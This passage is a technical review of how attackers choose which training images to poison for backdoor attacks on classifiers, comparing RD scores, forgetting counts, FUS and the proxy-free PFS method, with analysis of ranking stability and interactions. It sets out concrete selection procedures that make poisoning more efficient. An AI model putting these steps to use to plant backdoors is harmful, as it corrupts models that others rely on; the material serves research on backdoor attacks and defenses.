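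Even a perfectly stable order would not make a sample's score equal to its contribution, because near-duplicates could all score highly in every pool. Yang and colleagues criticize scoring samples one by one for this reason. Their method picks one image from each of many groups of similar images, and it achieved higher attack success than RD in all six of their main comparisons.

### Results with a few dozen poisoned images

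In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, Wu and colleagues poisoned 30 to 70 images, or 0.06% to 0.14% of the training set, with a small yellow square as the trigger. They ran each scored search three times and random selection ten times. RD did about as well as forgetting counts at the higher poisoning ratios and better at the lowest ones. Both gave more consistent results than random selection.

They suggest that RD wins at the lowest ratios because similar samples can have the same integer count. They did not test this, and the pool-size experiments by Xia and colleagues suggest that ties at zero should be less common in small pools. Samples that the network never learns could also explain the result. With only 30 poisoned images, the network may take longer to learn the trigger, and more samples may never be classified as the target class. The loop would keep these samples when scoring by RD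 but discard them when scoring by forgetting counts.

Yang and colleagues compared the methods again with even fewer poisoned images, using five runs each. Their scoring model and victim had closely related but different architectures. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and a small patch as the trigger, mean attack success was 81.2% for random selection, 86.1% for forgetting counts and 91.1% for RD, with standard deviations of 2.3, 3.9 and 4.1 points. Across three data sets and two triggers, RD always beat random selection, by 1.2 to 19.1 points, and it beat forgetting counts in five of the six cases. This is stronger evidence that RD helps than the original experiments alone, because another group ran the comparison and reported all the standard deviations.

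Attack success also depends on the target class. When Yang and colleagues made "frog" the target on CIFAR-10, success fell to about 70% with RD and about 45% with random selection. RD still gave a large gain, but someone who had tested only an easier target would have expected a much stronger attack. Wu and colleagues used one target class per data set.

They also attacked classifiers for point clouds, which represent a three-dimensional object as a set of points. On ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed objects, RD used nearly half as many poisoned samples as forgetting counts and achieved about the same success. On ScanObject, which contains scans of real indoor objects, neither score worked as well, even with up to 9% of the data poisoned.

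Wu and colleagues attribute the weak results to the classifier. Across five combinations of data set and network, attack success was higher where the network classified ordinary objects more accurately. They argue that a network extracting few features from its inputs is also likely to miss the trigger. But the five cases also differ in their triggers and poisoning ratios, so the comparison doesn't show that accuracy was the cause.

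Another problem is that the point-cloud triggers come from the target class. For ModelNet40, Wu and colleagues placed a small model of an airplane inside each object, and the target class was "airplane". For ScanObject, they replaced some of the points with points from a bag, and the target class was "bag". A network trained only on clean data might therefore already assign some triggered objects to the target class. These attacks are probably easier to learn than attacks with arbitrary triggers, which makes the weak results on ScanObject more surprising.

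### How the ranking changes during training

RD works only if the attacker computes it early. Wu and colleagues varied how long the scoring model trained, up to about 25 epochs, on CIFAR-10 with 50 poisoned images. Selection by RD worked best after a few epochs and then deteriorated, and beyond about 15 epochs the selected sets did worse than random ones. Forgetting counts were almost useless early on and improved with longer training.

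A worse result than random selection suggests that the late ranking tends to favour less useful samples, because scores that were only noise would do about as well as random selection. Wu and colleagues do not say how many runs each point represents, so the size of the gap is uncertain. They explain that by this stage the network has almost fitted the influential samples, which lowers their RD scores. The loop then discards these samples, which it was meant to find, and keeps those that the network still gets wrong. Some of the samples it keeps may be outliers that teach the network little about the trigger.

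Results on clean data support part of this explanation. Paul and colleagues kept 40% of CIFAR-10 and varied the range of scores from which they chose the images. The best subset excluded about 500 of the highest-scoring images. Many of the images with very high scores were blurred, showed objects from odd angles or had unusual backgrounds. When the researchers randomly changed some of the labels, the best subset excluded even more of the highest-scoring images.

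Paul and colleagues concluded that the order of clean examples by importance stays roughly the same throughout training. The poisoned samples in the experiment by Wu and colleagues behaved differently, probably because they all share the trigger, which lets the network fit most of them quickly.

The effect of training time also weakens the claim that order carries over between pools. Xia and colleagues found that a network learns the trigger sooner when the pool is larger, so six epochs on a large pool may bring it to a later stage of learning than six epochs on a small one. Pools of equal size could also differ in this way if one contains more images that make the trigger easy to learn. Two samples could then swap ranks only because the network has learned more of the trigger from one pool than from the other. For the same reason, a scoring time that works with 50 poisoned images may be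 too long with 500.

Neither the score nor the loop shows when the ranking has stopped being useful. Wu and colleagues found that point by training victim models on the selected sets and measuring attack success. The 60-epoch budget does not include the training this required.

### Scoring models that differ from the victim's

To test whether the attacker needs to know the victim's training settings, Wu and colleagues kept the victim fixed and changed the scoring model. The victim was a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD, a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.05. The table gives attack success in percent, with the reported spread in brackets. The last column gives the average success over all five poisoning ratios they tested.

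| Batch size, optimiser and learning rate of the scoring model | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio | Mean over five ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128, SGD, 0.05 (same as victim) | 94.0 (1.8) | 98.9 (0.5) | 96.1 |
| 128, Adam, 0.05 | 95.3 (1.3) | 99.2 (0.4) | 96.4 |
| 128, SGD, 0.01 | 93.5 (3.3) | 98.3 (1.1) | 95.4 |
| 128, Adam, 0.01 | 93.5 (2.1) | 97.8 (0.6) | 95.4 |
| 64, SGD, 0.01 | 93.5 (2.1) | 97.3 (2.2) | 95.3 |
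| 64, Adam, 0.05 | 92.1 (9.0) | 97.7 (1.0) | 95.0 |
| 64, Adam, 0.01 | 91.1 (6.1) | 96.4 (2.1) | 94.3 |
| Random selection | 85.7 (2.8) | 92.7 (5.5) | 89.6 |

The gain over random selection averages 6.5 points when the settings match and 4.7 points when all three differ, so most of the benefit remains. The spreads are too large to rank the individual settings, and in one case the spread of 9.0 points exceeds the gain of 6.4. A scoring model trained with Adam did slightly better on average than the exact match, but this is probably due to chance.

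These results probably contain two printing errors. The ratios in the original table run from 0.7% to 1.1%, while the other CIFAR-10 experiments use 0.07% to 0.11%, so the table's ratios are probably ten times too large. The rows for "64, SGD, 0.01" and "128, Adam, 0.01" also have identical values and spreads at the two lowest ratios. This is very unlikely to happen by chance and suggests that someone copied figures from one row to the other.

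The batch size may matter because it changes how far the scoring model has progressed. With half the batch size, six epochs include about as many parameter updates as twelve epochs at the larger size. In the three pairs of rows that differ only in batch size, mean success rates were 0.1, 1.1 and 1.3 points lower with the smaller batch. This fits the finding that late scores work less well, but differences this small could also be noise.

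All of these victims used SGD. Li and colleagues found that the gain from forgetting counts shrank most when the victim used Adam, and these tests do not show whether RD has the same weakness.

To test transfer between architectures, they scored samples with MobileNet or VGG16 and attacked a ResNet18. RD gave higher attack success than forgetting counts in both cases, especially at the lower ratios. They did not plot random selection, so the comparison shows which score transfers better but not how much of the gain over random selection remains.

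These tests also leave the trigger unchanged. *Influence-Based Fair Selection for Sample-Discriminative Backdoor Attacks* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2025) halved the trigger's strength on ImageNet-10, with 1% of the data poisoned. Attack success fell by more than 40% both for sets selected with RD and for those selected with forgetting counts. The paper attributes the fall to uneven selection across classes, which it demonstrates for forgetting counts. But a fainter trigger is harder to learn from any poison set, so some of the fall would probably occur with random selection too. Comparing selected and random sets at both trigger strengths would show whether the ranking itself had become less useful.

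## When sample rankings stay stable

The filter-and-refill loop relies on samples keeping their order, and there are several ways in which that order could change. A sample's score depends on the circumstances in which the attacker computes it, so one can write it as

$$s(x;\, P, r, e, M),$$

where $P$ is the pool, $r$ is the random seed that fixes the starting parameters and the shuffling, $e$ is the number of epochs before scoring, and $M$ is the scoring model with its training settings. Rank stability means that if $x$ scores higher than $y$, it still does so after one of these four changes.

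Changing the pool $P$ tests whether the ranking holds across pools, as Wu and colleagues assumed. Changing the seed $r$ tests whether it holds across training runs. Changing $e$ tests whether it matters when the attacker computes the score, and replacing $M$ with the victim's model and settings tests whether the ranking transfers. A ranking can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, it could be the same for every seed and still reverse late in training. The loop changes the pool and the seed together in every round, so we cannot tell from its records which change made two samples swap places.

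Even when a score is stable, the attacker needs it to rank samples in the order of their contributions. An image's average brightness, for example, is the same in every pool and under every seed, but ranking images by brightness probably would not produce a strong poison set.

### What the loop finds if the order is fixed

The calculations in this section follow from the printed algorithm but are not published results. Suppose the ranking of the samples never changes and has no ties. The pool holds $K$ samples, and each cut leaves $m = (1-\alpha)K$ of them. After the first cut, the best $m$ of the $K$ samples scored remain.

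Now suppose that the survivors are the best $m$ of all samples scored so far, and the loop adds $\alpha K$ new ones. Every sample in the new best $m$ is in the pool, because it is either one of the new samples or an old one that was already among the best $m$. The next cut therefore leaves the best $m$ of the larger collection, and the same argument applies to every later round. Under a fixed order, the loop is an exact search for the top $m$, and discarded samples never need to be reconsidered.

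In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, with $K = 500$, $\alpha = 0.5$, $N = 10$ and no repeat draws, the last cut therefore leaves the best 250 of 2,750 samples.

The attacker could use the same ten training runs to score ten separate pools of 500 samples, or 5,000 in all. If scores were free of noise and comparable between pools, the attacker could merge the ten lists and take the best 250 of 5,000, which is the top 5% instead of the top 9% with refilling. Refilling can therefore be the better choice only if scores are noisy or not comparable between pools.

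Scores may not be comparable across pools even when the order of the samples is fixed. If a network learns the trigger quickly from one pool, all the RD scores in that pool may be low. Carrying survivors over puts old and new samples on the same scale. But an attacker with ten separate pools could avoid comparing scores across them by taking the best 25 samples from each. Under a fixed order, those 250 samples would on average rank above 97.4% of all candidates, compared with 95.4% for the loop's survivors.

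Noise is a better reason to refill, because each survivor gets a new score in every round. Suppose a good sample passes each cut with probability 0.9, a mediocre one passes with probability 0.5, and the rounds are independent. The good sample survives five rounds 59% of the time and the mediocre one 3% of the time. The good sample is therefore 1.8 times as likely as the mediocre one to survive one cut, and about 19 times as likely to survive five. The loop also loses 41% of the good samples, but this matters little if the candidate set contains many more of them than the attacker needs.

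Repeated cuts remove only the noise that changes from round to round, so a blurred image that always scores highly but contributes little will survive every cut.

### Agreement between random seeds

Most measurements of rank stability come from research on clean data. Toneva and colleagues counted forgetting events on CIFAR-10 under ten seeds. Counts from two seeds had an average correlation of 0.892. When the researchers summed the counts within two groups of five seeds, the correlation between the groups was 0.976. The Spearman-Brown formula from test theory predicts this value if the noise in different runs is independent, so for forgetting counts on clean data, averaging over runs works as well as one could hope.

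Gradient length is much noisier. Paul and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.75 between gradient lengths from one untrained network and the average over ten. This implies a correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.6 between two single networks, depending on whether the average included the network it was compared with. Averaging over more than 10 to 20 runs added little.

Such correlations give rough chances of passing a cut if we assume that the true values and the noise are normally distributed and that the loop discards the lower half of a random pool. With a correlation of 0.5 between seeds, a sample better than 90% of the candidates passes with probability 0.9 and an average one with probability 0.5, the figures used in the survival example. With a correlation of 0.1, the better sample would pass only two times in three. Later rounds are harder to pass because half of the pool has already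 survived at least one cut.

In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) tested how often samples cross a cutoff in the ranking. They trained a small image network 40 times on CIFAR-10 and computed a range of scores, including forgetting counts and the formula behind the RD score. Even when they averaged each score over five runs, a typical image's rank differed between two such averages by 3% to 10% of the data set, depending on the score, or 1,500 to 5,000 places out of 50,000. When they split the images into an upper and a lower half by score, 5% to 20% changed halves between one five-run average and another.

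This split corresponds to $\alpha = 0.5$, but the loop makes each cut after a single run, so more of its samples should change sides. Many of them probably lie close to the cut, where exchanging one sample for another makes little difference. Scores generally varied most for the hardest examples, which is a bigger problem. Toneva and colleagues likewise found they could rank the least-forgotten examples with confidence. Seed noise is therefore smaller at the bottom of the ranking, which the loop discards, than at the top, which it is meant to find.

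*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) reports a similar range for data attribution methods, which estimate how much each training example influenced a model's behaviour. In models pretrained on synthetic tables, its measure of ranking stability across seeds and checkpoints was 0.85 for influence functions, 0.80 for TracIn, 0.78 for TRAK, and 0.70 for a method based on similar internal representations. The first three methods are gradient-based. When the researchers grouped the training tasks by the mechanism that had generated them, all four values rose slightly, to between 0.72 and 0.91. They suggest that small estimation errors can reorder examples that could substitute for each other. They also stress that two methods can each be repeatable and still disagree about which examples matter.

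*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that rankings of the training examples behind specific mechanisms in language models are highly consistent across seeds. Stability also depends on the estimator. In *f-INE* (2025), the relative variation of influence scores across three seeds was on average 64% lower with a new estimator than with an existing one called LESS.

In reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own outputs, attribution can be much less repeatable. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tests whether a gradient-based score can pick out the outputs that taught a language model a behaviour. For one trained model, the score did better than chance on one batch of outputs (0.62, where 0.5 is chance). On a fresh batch from the same unchanged model, it reached only 0.53, which was indistinguishable from chance.

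### Changes during training and between models

Toneva and colleagues ranked samples by forgetting count at different points in a 200-epoch run and compared each ranking with the final one. Agreement was good after 25 epochs, and the order was very stable after 75. But some agreement is inevitable because the count is cumulative, so the final counts include every event in the earlier ones. An RD score reflects only a single moment in training, so RD rankings don't have this built-in agreement.

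In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Hoogland (2025) argues that networks learn in distinct stages and that one example's effect on another can peak or change sign between stages. He first confirmed this in a toy model that learns a hierarchy of categories, then found that changes in influence matched known learning stages in language models. An example that helps with a coarse distinction early in training could therefore interfere with a finer one later.

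With a backdoor, the obvious candidate for such a transition is the point at which the network learns the trigger. This could help explain why selection by late RD scores produced worse sets than random selection, although Wu and colleagues did not compare the rankings before and after that point.

Rankings transfer fairly well between architectures on clean data. Toneva and colleagues found a reasonably strong overlap between the examples never forgotten by a small convolutional network and those never forgotten by the much deeper ResNet18. Paul and colleagues used the formula behind the RD score to choose training subsets for a VGG13, and the final accuracy was the same whether the scores came from a VGG13 or a ResNet18. They also found that averaging scores over nine networks with different learning rates and weight decays worked as well as averaging over nine networks with the best settings.

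These results concern averages over nine or ten networks, while the attacker in the loop has only one. They also show that two rankings lead to equally good subsets, which can happen even when the rankings differ. Kwok and colleagues found that changing the architecture significantly changed the scores of many examples, and that the scores of eight carefully chosen images were enough to tell a VGG from a ResNet. Both findings can be true, because rankings need to agree only roughly when half of a data set is removed, but choosing 50 images out of 50,000 requires them to agree on the highest-ranked images.

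In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested how small a scoring model can be. They trained language models of several sizes on ten data distributions and compared their losses. A 57-million-parameter model generally ranked the distributions much as a 760-million-parameter model did, though it took 175 times less computation to train. This held even on some tasks where the small model answered no better than chance. A 40-million-parameter model, trained with 370 times less computation than the large one, agreed poorly with it on two of six test sets.

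Khaddaj and colleagues also used small image networks to estimate the influence of individual training examples on a large one. They tested the estimates by training on random subsets and computing the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses. On ImageNet, the correlation fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the scoring network was 1,000 times smaller. They attribute the low correlations at both sizes to weak estimation methods and randomness in training. If the same holds for poisoned data, replacing the victim's architecture with a smaller one may add less error to an attacker's score than the score already contains.

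### How interactions can change the order

The studies of seeds and training time keep the training set fixed, so they don't show whether rankings stay stable when the pool changes, which is the most important question for the loop. Although the 500 poisoned images are only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data, the network learns the trigger from them alone, so half of its examples of the trigger change when the loop replaces half of the pool.

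To see when a new pool can change the order of contributions, one can write attack success as a sum of individual effects and pair interactions:

$$A(S) = c + \sum_{i \in S} a_i + \sum_{\substack{i,j \in S \\ i<j}} b_{ij}.$$

Here $c$ is the success rate without poisoned samples, and $a_i$ is the effect of sample $i$ alone. The interaction $b_{ij}$ is the joint effect of samples $i$ and $j$ minus the sum of their separate effects. It is negative if the samples are redundant and positive if they reinforce each other. Muhamed and colleagues study such interactions in language models. They use the same expansion and allow for terms with three or more samples.

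Suppose samples $i$ and $j$ compete for the last place in a set that already contains a group $T$ of $K-1$ others. Sample $i$ would contribute $a_i + \sum_{k \in T} b_{ik}$, and $j$ would contribute $a_j + \sum_{k \in T} b_{jk}$. Sample $i$ therefore contributes more in every possible group if

$$a_i - a_j > \max_{T} \sum_{k \in T} \left(b_{jk} - b_{ik}\right).$$

In words, the gap between two samples' individual effects must exceed the largest possible difference between their summed interactions. If this holds for every pair of candidates, the $K$ samples with the largest individual effects form the best set, because swapping a weaker sample in any other set for a missing stronger one always increases attack success.

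This can fail with three samples. Suppose the individual effects are $a = (5, 4, 3)$, $b_{12} = -4$, and the other interactions are zero. Samples 1 and 2 are the best on their own, but they are the worst pair because together they achieve only $5 + 4 - 4 = 5$, while samples 1 and 3 achieve 8 and samples 2 and 3 achieve 7.

The condition identifies where the ranking changes. Sample 2 contributes 4 on its own and sample 3 contributes 3, but once sample 1 is included, sample 2 adds nothing while sample 3 still adds 3. Their interactions with sample 1 differ by 4, which is more than the gap of 1 between their individual contributions.

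The condition is very strict for large sets. If no interaction exceeds $\beta$ in magnitude, the right-hand side can be as large as $2(K-1)\beta$. With $K = 500$, a gap of one percentage point guarantees a fixed order only if no interaction exceeds about 0.001 percentage points in magnitude.

Rankings are much more stable in random pools than in the worst case. If interactions vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two samples' summed interactions has a standard deviation of about $32\sigma$ for $K = 500$, so a gap several times larger than that would nearly always preserve their order. Interactions that all samples share don't affect the order, because they cancel in the difference. For example, when attack success approaches 100%, every sample contributes less, but the ranking need not change. The order is most likely to change when some samples are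 redundant with many members of the pool and others are not, as with a large cluster of similar images.

This analysis covers contributions, but the scores also depend on the pool in their own way. The direct test suggested earlier, which compares the order of a fixed group of samples across pools, would also need several seeds per pool, because otherwise ordinary noise would look like an effect of the pool. If the order differed no more between two pools than between two seeds within one pool, the pool would have no noticeable effect on it.

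### Stable scores and unstable contributions

Paul and colleagues originally reported that gradient lengths in untrained networks could identify useful training examples. Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, could not reproduce this and traced the original result to a software bug. Paul and colleagues state in their corrected paper that these early scores select poor subsets. These same scores had the 0.75 correlation, so a score can be fairly repeatable and still be a poor guide to which samples are useful.

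Contributions, by contrast, matter by definition but are very hard to measure. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) estimated the value of 20 CIFAR-10 images in five training runs that differed only in their seeds. The leave-one-out value, the clean-data equivalent of a contribution, is the change in test accuracy when one image is missing from the training set. Its average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001. The correlation was 0.038 for the Shapley value, a weighted average of an image's contributions to subsets of different sizes.

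Removing one image affects accuracy much less than changing the seed does, so the noise hides any true order among the images. These figures therefore do not show that the true contributions change from run to run. Each image probably matters more in a set of 30 poisoned images, but attack success also varies between seeds. An attacker who ranked samples using one run for each could easily get a nearly random order.

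Wang and Jia looked for a value that keeps its order under such noise. They define the safety margin as the largest error in the measured performance scores that cannot reverse any pair of samples that the true scores clearly distinguish. Among a broad family of values that includes leave-one-out and Shapley, the Banzhaf value has the largest margin:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \left[U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S)\right],$$

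where $N$ is the set of all $n$ samples and $U$ is the performance after training. The Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight, so no single noisy measurement counts for much. It can also be estimated efficiently, because each trained model provides information about every sample: one compares the average performance of the subsets that contain it with that of the subsets that do not. On the 20 images, the correlation between runs rose to 0.856.

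Averaging over subsets also partly accounts for interactions. In the pair model above, the Banzhaf value of sample $i$ is $a_i$ plus half the sum of its interactions. The three samples have values 3, 2 and 3, so the top two are samples 1 and 3, which do form the best pair. But one number per sample is not always enough to find the best set. With $a = (5, 5, 2, 2)$ and $b_{12} = -5$ as the only interaction, the values are 2.5, 2.5, 2 and 2. The attacker would choose samples 1 and 2 and achieve 5, although samples 1 and 3 would achieve 7.

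A more stable value is also not always more useful. Wang and Jia tested how well different values identify mislabeled images and records in 13 data sets, scoring each value from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, the Banzhaf value scored 0.22, Shapley 0.15 and leave-one-out 0.09. On four of the other data sets, Shapley scored higher than Banzhaf, in one case by 0.65 to 0.47.

The choice of test inputs can change the ranking too. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) ranks 200 training examples by their influence on how a language model handles harmful requests. Rankings from two test sets of harmful requests, with different proportions of outcomes, had a correlation of 0.86 and shared 40 of their top 50 examples. The ranking from a third test set, which also contained harmless requests, had lower correlations with those two, between 0.63 and 0.72. An attacker who ranks samples using a different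 kind of triggered input may therefore get a somewhat different top group.

### Adding up individual effects

If interactions were small, the sum of the individual effects would predict the effect of a group. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested this on five data sets in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They used influence functions, which estimate from gradients and curvature how a model would change without a given sample. For each data set, they formed 1,700 groups, each with between 0.25% and 25% of the training data, and retrained the model without each group. Many groups consisted of similar samples, chosen to make the estimate as inaccurate as possible.

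The summed estimates usually understated the size of the effect, sometimes by a lot. But they ranked the groups almost correctly, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. The ranking matters more than the size for selection, so this is encouraging evidence for methods that add up scores.

The evidence for this correlation comes from logistic regression and its multi-class version, where training has a single best solution. Koh and colleagues also show that the correlation need not hold in general. The largest groups were a hundred times larger than the smallest, and larger groups tend to have larger effects, which could account for part of the correlation. An attacker compares sets of equal size, and choosing the best of them is harder than ranking groups that differ widely.

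*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studies the harder problem of finding the $k$ training samples whose removal would change a model's prediction the most. The simplest method computes each sample's individual effect once and takes the top $k$. The paper proves that this method can fail even in linear regression, and even if every individual effect is exact.

In one type of failure, which they call amplification, similar samples conceal each other's importance. Removing one of two identical samples has little effect because the other remains. In linear regression, removing all $c$ copies of a sample has

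$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one, where $h$ is the sample's leverage, a measure of how strongly it determines the model's prediction at its own position. For two copies with $h = 0.4$, the ratio is 6, although adding the individual effects would predict 2. A one-pass ranking can therefore miss the most influential pair. The opposite failure is cancellation. Two samples can have the largest individual effects and still change the prediction less together than one of them does alone.

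An attacker's estimate of how much near-duplicate poison samples contribute depends on whether the attacker removes samples or adds them. Removing one sample from a set underrates it, because its near-duplicate remains and has a similar effect. Adding each sample separately to the clean data overrates the pair, because the second contributes little once the first is present.

Hu and colleagues also analysed an adaptive greedy method, which refits the model after each choice and recalculates the effects of the remaining samples. In the three-sample example, an attacker would take sample 1, find that sample 2 now adds nothing, and choose sample 3. They proved that the method solves the cancellation problem for two samples if the most influential single sample belongs to the best pair. In experiments on concrete strength, synthetic waveforms and handwritten digits, the adaptive method beat the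 one-pass method at every subset size. The digit experiment used a small neural network and averaged over five models to reduce noise from random seeds.

The proviso is necessary. Suppose $a = (5, 4, 4)$, and sample 1 has an interaction of $-4$ with each of the others. The adaptive method takes sample 1 first and cannot exceed 5 because it cannot undo that choice, while samples 2 and 3 together achieve 8. Hu and colleagues suspect that better selection will always require more computation.

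Like the adaptive method, the filter-and-refill loop rescores the samples it keeps after the rest of the set has changed. It can also drop a sample that it kept earlier, so it can correct some mistakes that the adaptive method cannot. But it discards samples in bulk, so if two similar samples each score low because the other is present, it can remove both at once even though the set needed one of them. Discarding one sample at a time would allow the other to be rescored first, but with a pool of 500 and $\alpha = 0.5$, that would take 250 training runs per round instead of one.

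## Selection without a trial attack

Forgetting counts and RD scores both come from a trial attack, in which the attacker trains a scoring model on data that already contain the trigger. Li, Sun and colleagues, the group behind FUS, proposed a way to avoid this step in *A Proxy-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023). Their method, the Proxy-Free Strategy (PFS), scores each image with a network trained only on clean data. Its scores don't depend on the pool, so its results show what a search can gain from a perfectly stable ranking.

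### When the victim trains differently

The group abandoned the trial attack because the victim may train under different conditions from those used in the search. To test this, Li, Sun and colleagues used FUS to select 500 CIFAR-10 images, training a VGG-16 with SGD on randomly cropped and flipped images. They blended a second image faintly into each picture as the trigger. They then trained victims that used only cropping, only flipping, rotation, colour changes or no such augmentation. In a second test, they kept the original augmentation and changed the architecture, the optimiser or both. For comparison, they repeated the search under each victim's own settings.

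They report that both kinds of mismatch weakened the selected sets, but they show the comparison with the repeated searches only in graphs. Their tables show how much of the gain remains by comparing FUS with random selection.

Against a VGG-16 with the same augmentation as the scoring model, FUS raised attack success from 82.7% to 91.1%, a gain of 8.4 percentage points. The gain was 8.9 points with flipping alone, 7.3 with cropping alone, 6.6 without augmentation and 6.4 with rotation. Random sets failed more often in the last three cases, but FUS removed only about a third of those failures, compared with about half with the matching augmentation or flipping alone.

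Across three architectures, FUS gained 6.0 to 9.8 points against victims trained with SGD and 4.7 to 5.6 points against victims trained with Adam. The gain was smaller with Adam partly because random sets already did better against those victims. It was also smaller with Adam in the group's VGG-13 experiments.

FUS always outperformed random selection in these tables, which cover CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Excluding cases where random sets already reached 95% or more, its smallest gain was 2.0 points, when the target class was "cat" and the victim used rotation. The gain was 5.6 points when the augmentation matched. RD also kept most of its gain in the mismatch tests by Wu and colleagues.

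### Similar pairs and the top-500 result

PFS measures how little the trigger changes an image in the eyes of a pretrained network. A feature extractor $E$ turns an image into a list of numbers that describes its content. The score is the cosine similarity between the descriptions of the clean image and its triggered copy:

$$s(x) = \frac{E(x) \cdot E(\tau(x))}{\|E(x)\|\,\|E(\tau(x))\|}.$$

The score is 1 if the trigger leaves the direction of the feature vector unchanged, and it falls as the trigger turns the vector further. Li, Sun and colleagues argue that pairs with high similarity are the hard cases in backdoor training. The two images in such a pair have nearly the same features but different labels, so the network has to use the trigger to tell them apart. The images that FUS selects have higher similarity than random images, which fits this idea.

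On CIFAR-10, poisoning 500 images drawn at random from the 5,000 with the highest similarity produced a stronger backdoor than poisoning 500 drawn at random from the whole data set. According to the first version of the paper, this set did slightly worse than the one FUS found. Poisoning the 500 images with the highest similarity produced a much stronger backdoor than poisoning the 500 with the lowest, but a weaker one than poisoning 500 random images.

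They attribute the failure of the top 500 to a lack of diversity. In a two-dimensional map of the features, the top 500 covered much less of the data set than the 500 drawn from the longer list. This explanation is plausible, but the map doesn't rule out that the images at the very top are weak individually, for example because the trigger is hardly visible on them. Putting a few of the top images into otherwise random sets could separate the two explanations. If they improved those sets, the problem would be redundancy.

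PFS follows directly from the result. For a poison set of $K$ images, it works as follows.

1. The attacker computes the similarity score for every image in the clean training set.
2. The attacker makes a shortlist of the $mK$ images with the highest scores.
3. The attacker draws $K$ images at random from the shortlist and adds the trigger and the target label.

The researchers used $m = 10$. With $m = 1$, the method takes the top $K$. With 500 poisoned images and $m = 100$, the shortlist contains all of CIFAR-10, so the method selects at random. As $m$ increased, attack success rose and then fell, as expected if both similarity and diversity matter.

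The top-500 result also shows how a filter-and-refill loop can fail when its ranking stays fixed. With this score, the last cut in the ten-round CIFAR-10 example would leave 250 images from roughly the top 9% of the candidate set, about as wide a range as the PFS shortlist. After a hundred rounds, the remaining images would come from little more than the top 1%, where selection did worse than chance, so the longer search would produce a weaker poison set despite its higher scores.

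Scores that depend on the pool may partly protect against this. If a pool contains many similar images, training on each one probably helps the network learn the others, so their forgetting counts should fall. The loop would then discard some of them.

### The argument from the neural tangent kernel

The revised version of the paper, *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* (Li, 2023), supports the preference for similar pairs with a theorem based on the neural tangent kernel. According to this theory, a sufficiently wide network trained in small steps behaves like kernel regression, so its output for a new input depends on a fixed measure of similarity, the kernel, between that input and each training sample. The proof assumes a radial basis function kernel, $k(a,b) = \exp(-\gamma\|a-b\|^2)$, which decreases with squared distance, and equal numbers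 of poisoned and clean samples.

A case with only two training samples, much simpler than the theorem, illustrates why similarity can help. Suppose kernel regression has to output 0 for a clean image and 1 for its triggered copy, where 1 stands for the target class. The trigger moves the training image a distance $d$ in feature space and moves a test image a distance $u$ in the same direction. The two clean images have a kernel similarity of $g$ and differ only at right angles to that direction. The output for the triggered test image is then

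$$f = g \cdot \frac{e^{-\gamma(u-d)^2} - e^{-\gamma(u^2+d^2)}}{1 - e^{-2\gamma d^2}}.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, a model trained on a shift of 0.5 responds to a test shift of 1 with an output of $1.25g$. A model trained on a shift of 1 responds to a test shift of 0.5 with only $0.57g$. Training on a pair that the trigger barely separates makes the model more sensitive to the trigger, so it also reacts where the trigger has a larger effect. (The response fades again if the test shift is very much larger.)

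Diversity matters because of the factor $g$, which is close to zero when the test image is unlike the training image, however similar their poisoned versions are. A poison set drawn from one region of the feature space would therefore leave the model unresponsive to poisoned test images from other regions.

The theorem's assumptions differ greatly from the conditions of the attack it is meant to explain. At a poisoning ratio of 1%, there are 100 clean images for every poisoned one, and a real network's features change during training, whereas the theorem's kernel stays fixed. An argument based on similarity alone would also predict that the top 500 beat a random set, so at most it explains why they beat the bottom 500.

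### Success rates and computing time

Li, Sun and colleagues compared PFS with FUS and random selection on CIFAR-10 under 54 combinations of three triggers, six augmentation settings and three architectures, averaging five runs for each. PFS beat random selection in all 54 combinations and beat FUS in 48. Its average gain over random selection was 4.4 points with a patch trigger, 7.4 with the blended trigger, and 6.6 with a pattern the attacker had optimised on a clean model. When the poisoning ratio rose from 1% to 2%, the gains with the patch and blended triggers shrank to 2.3 and 4.0 points, as random sets came closer to 100%.

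The table shows attack success with the blended trigger at a ratio of 1%, averaged over five of the six augmentation settings. It leaves out colour changes because the published values for random selection, PFS and FUS are identical for all three architectures in that row, which is probably a copying error.

| Victim's architecture | Random | PFS | FUS | FUS+PFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (same as the FUS scoring model) | 80.6% | 85.8% | 88.2% | 89.8% |
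| ResNet-18 | 83.7% | 91.7% | 90.3% | 93.8% |
| PreAct-ResNet-18 | 85.1% | 93.0% | 91.3% | 94.6% |

FUS wins when its scoring model has the victim's architecture, and PFS wins otherwise. All six of FUS's wins among the 54 combinations came with the blended trigger, five of them against VGG-16. When the architecture changed, the gain from FUS fell by only about one point while the gain from PFS rose by nearly three, so the winner changed mainly because PFS did well against the other two networks. PFS used a ResNet-18 as its feature extractor, which may have helped against victims of the same family, although there is no such pattern in the results for the other two triggers.

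Selection without a trial attack also depends on the victim's training for its results. Against victims trained with Adam at a learning rate of 0.0005, PFS beat random selection by only 1.4 to 1.6 points with the patch trigger, while FUS gained 3.0 to 4.3 points. PFS ranked the images the same way for all victims, but how much the selected images contributed to the backdoor varied.

Results were similar on datasets with more classes. On CIFAR-100, PFS beat random selection in every setting and did at least as well as FUS in 49 of 54. On Tiny-ImageNet, it beat FUS in 45 of 54 settings. The tabulated Tiny-ImageNet results give average gains over random selection of 4.4, 8.4 and 7.2 points for the three triggers, but the first two figures are each a point higher in the paper's text.

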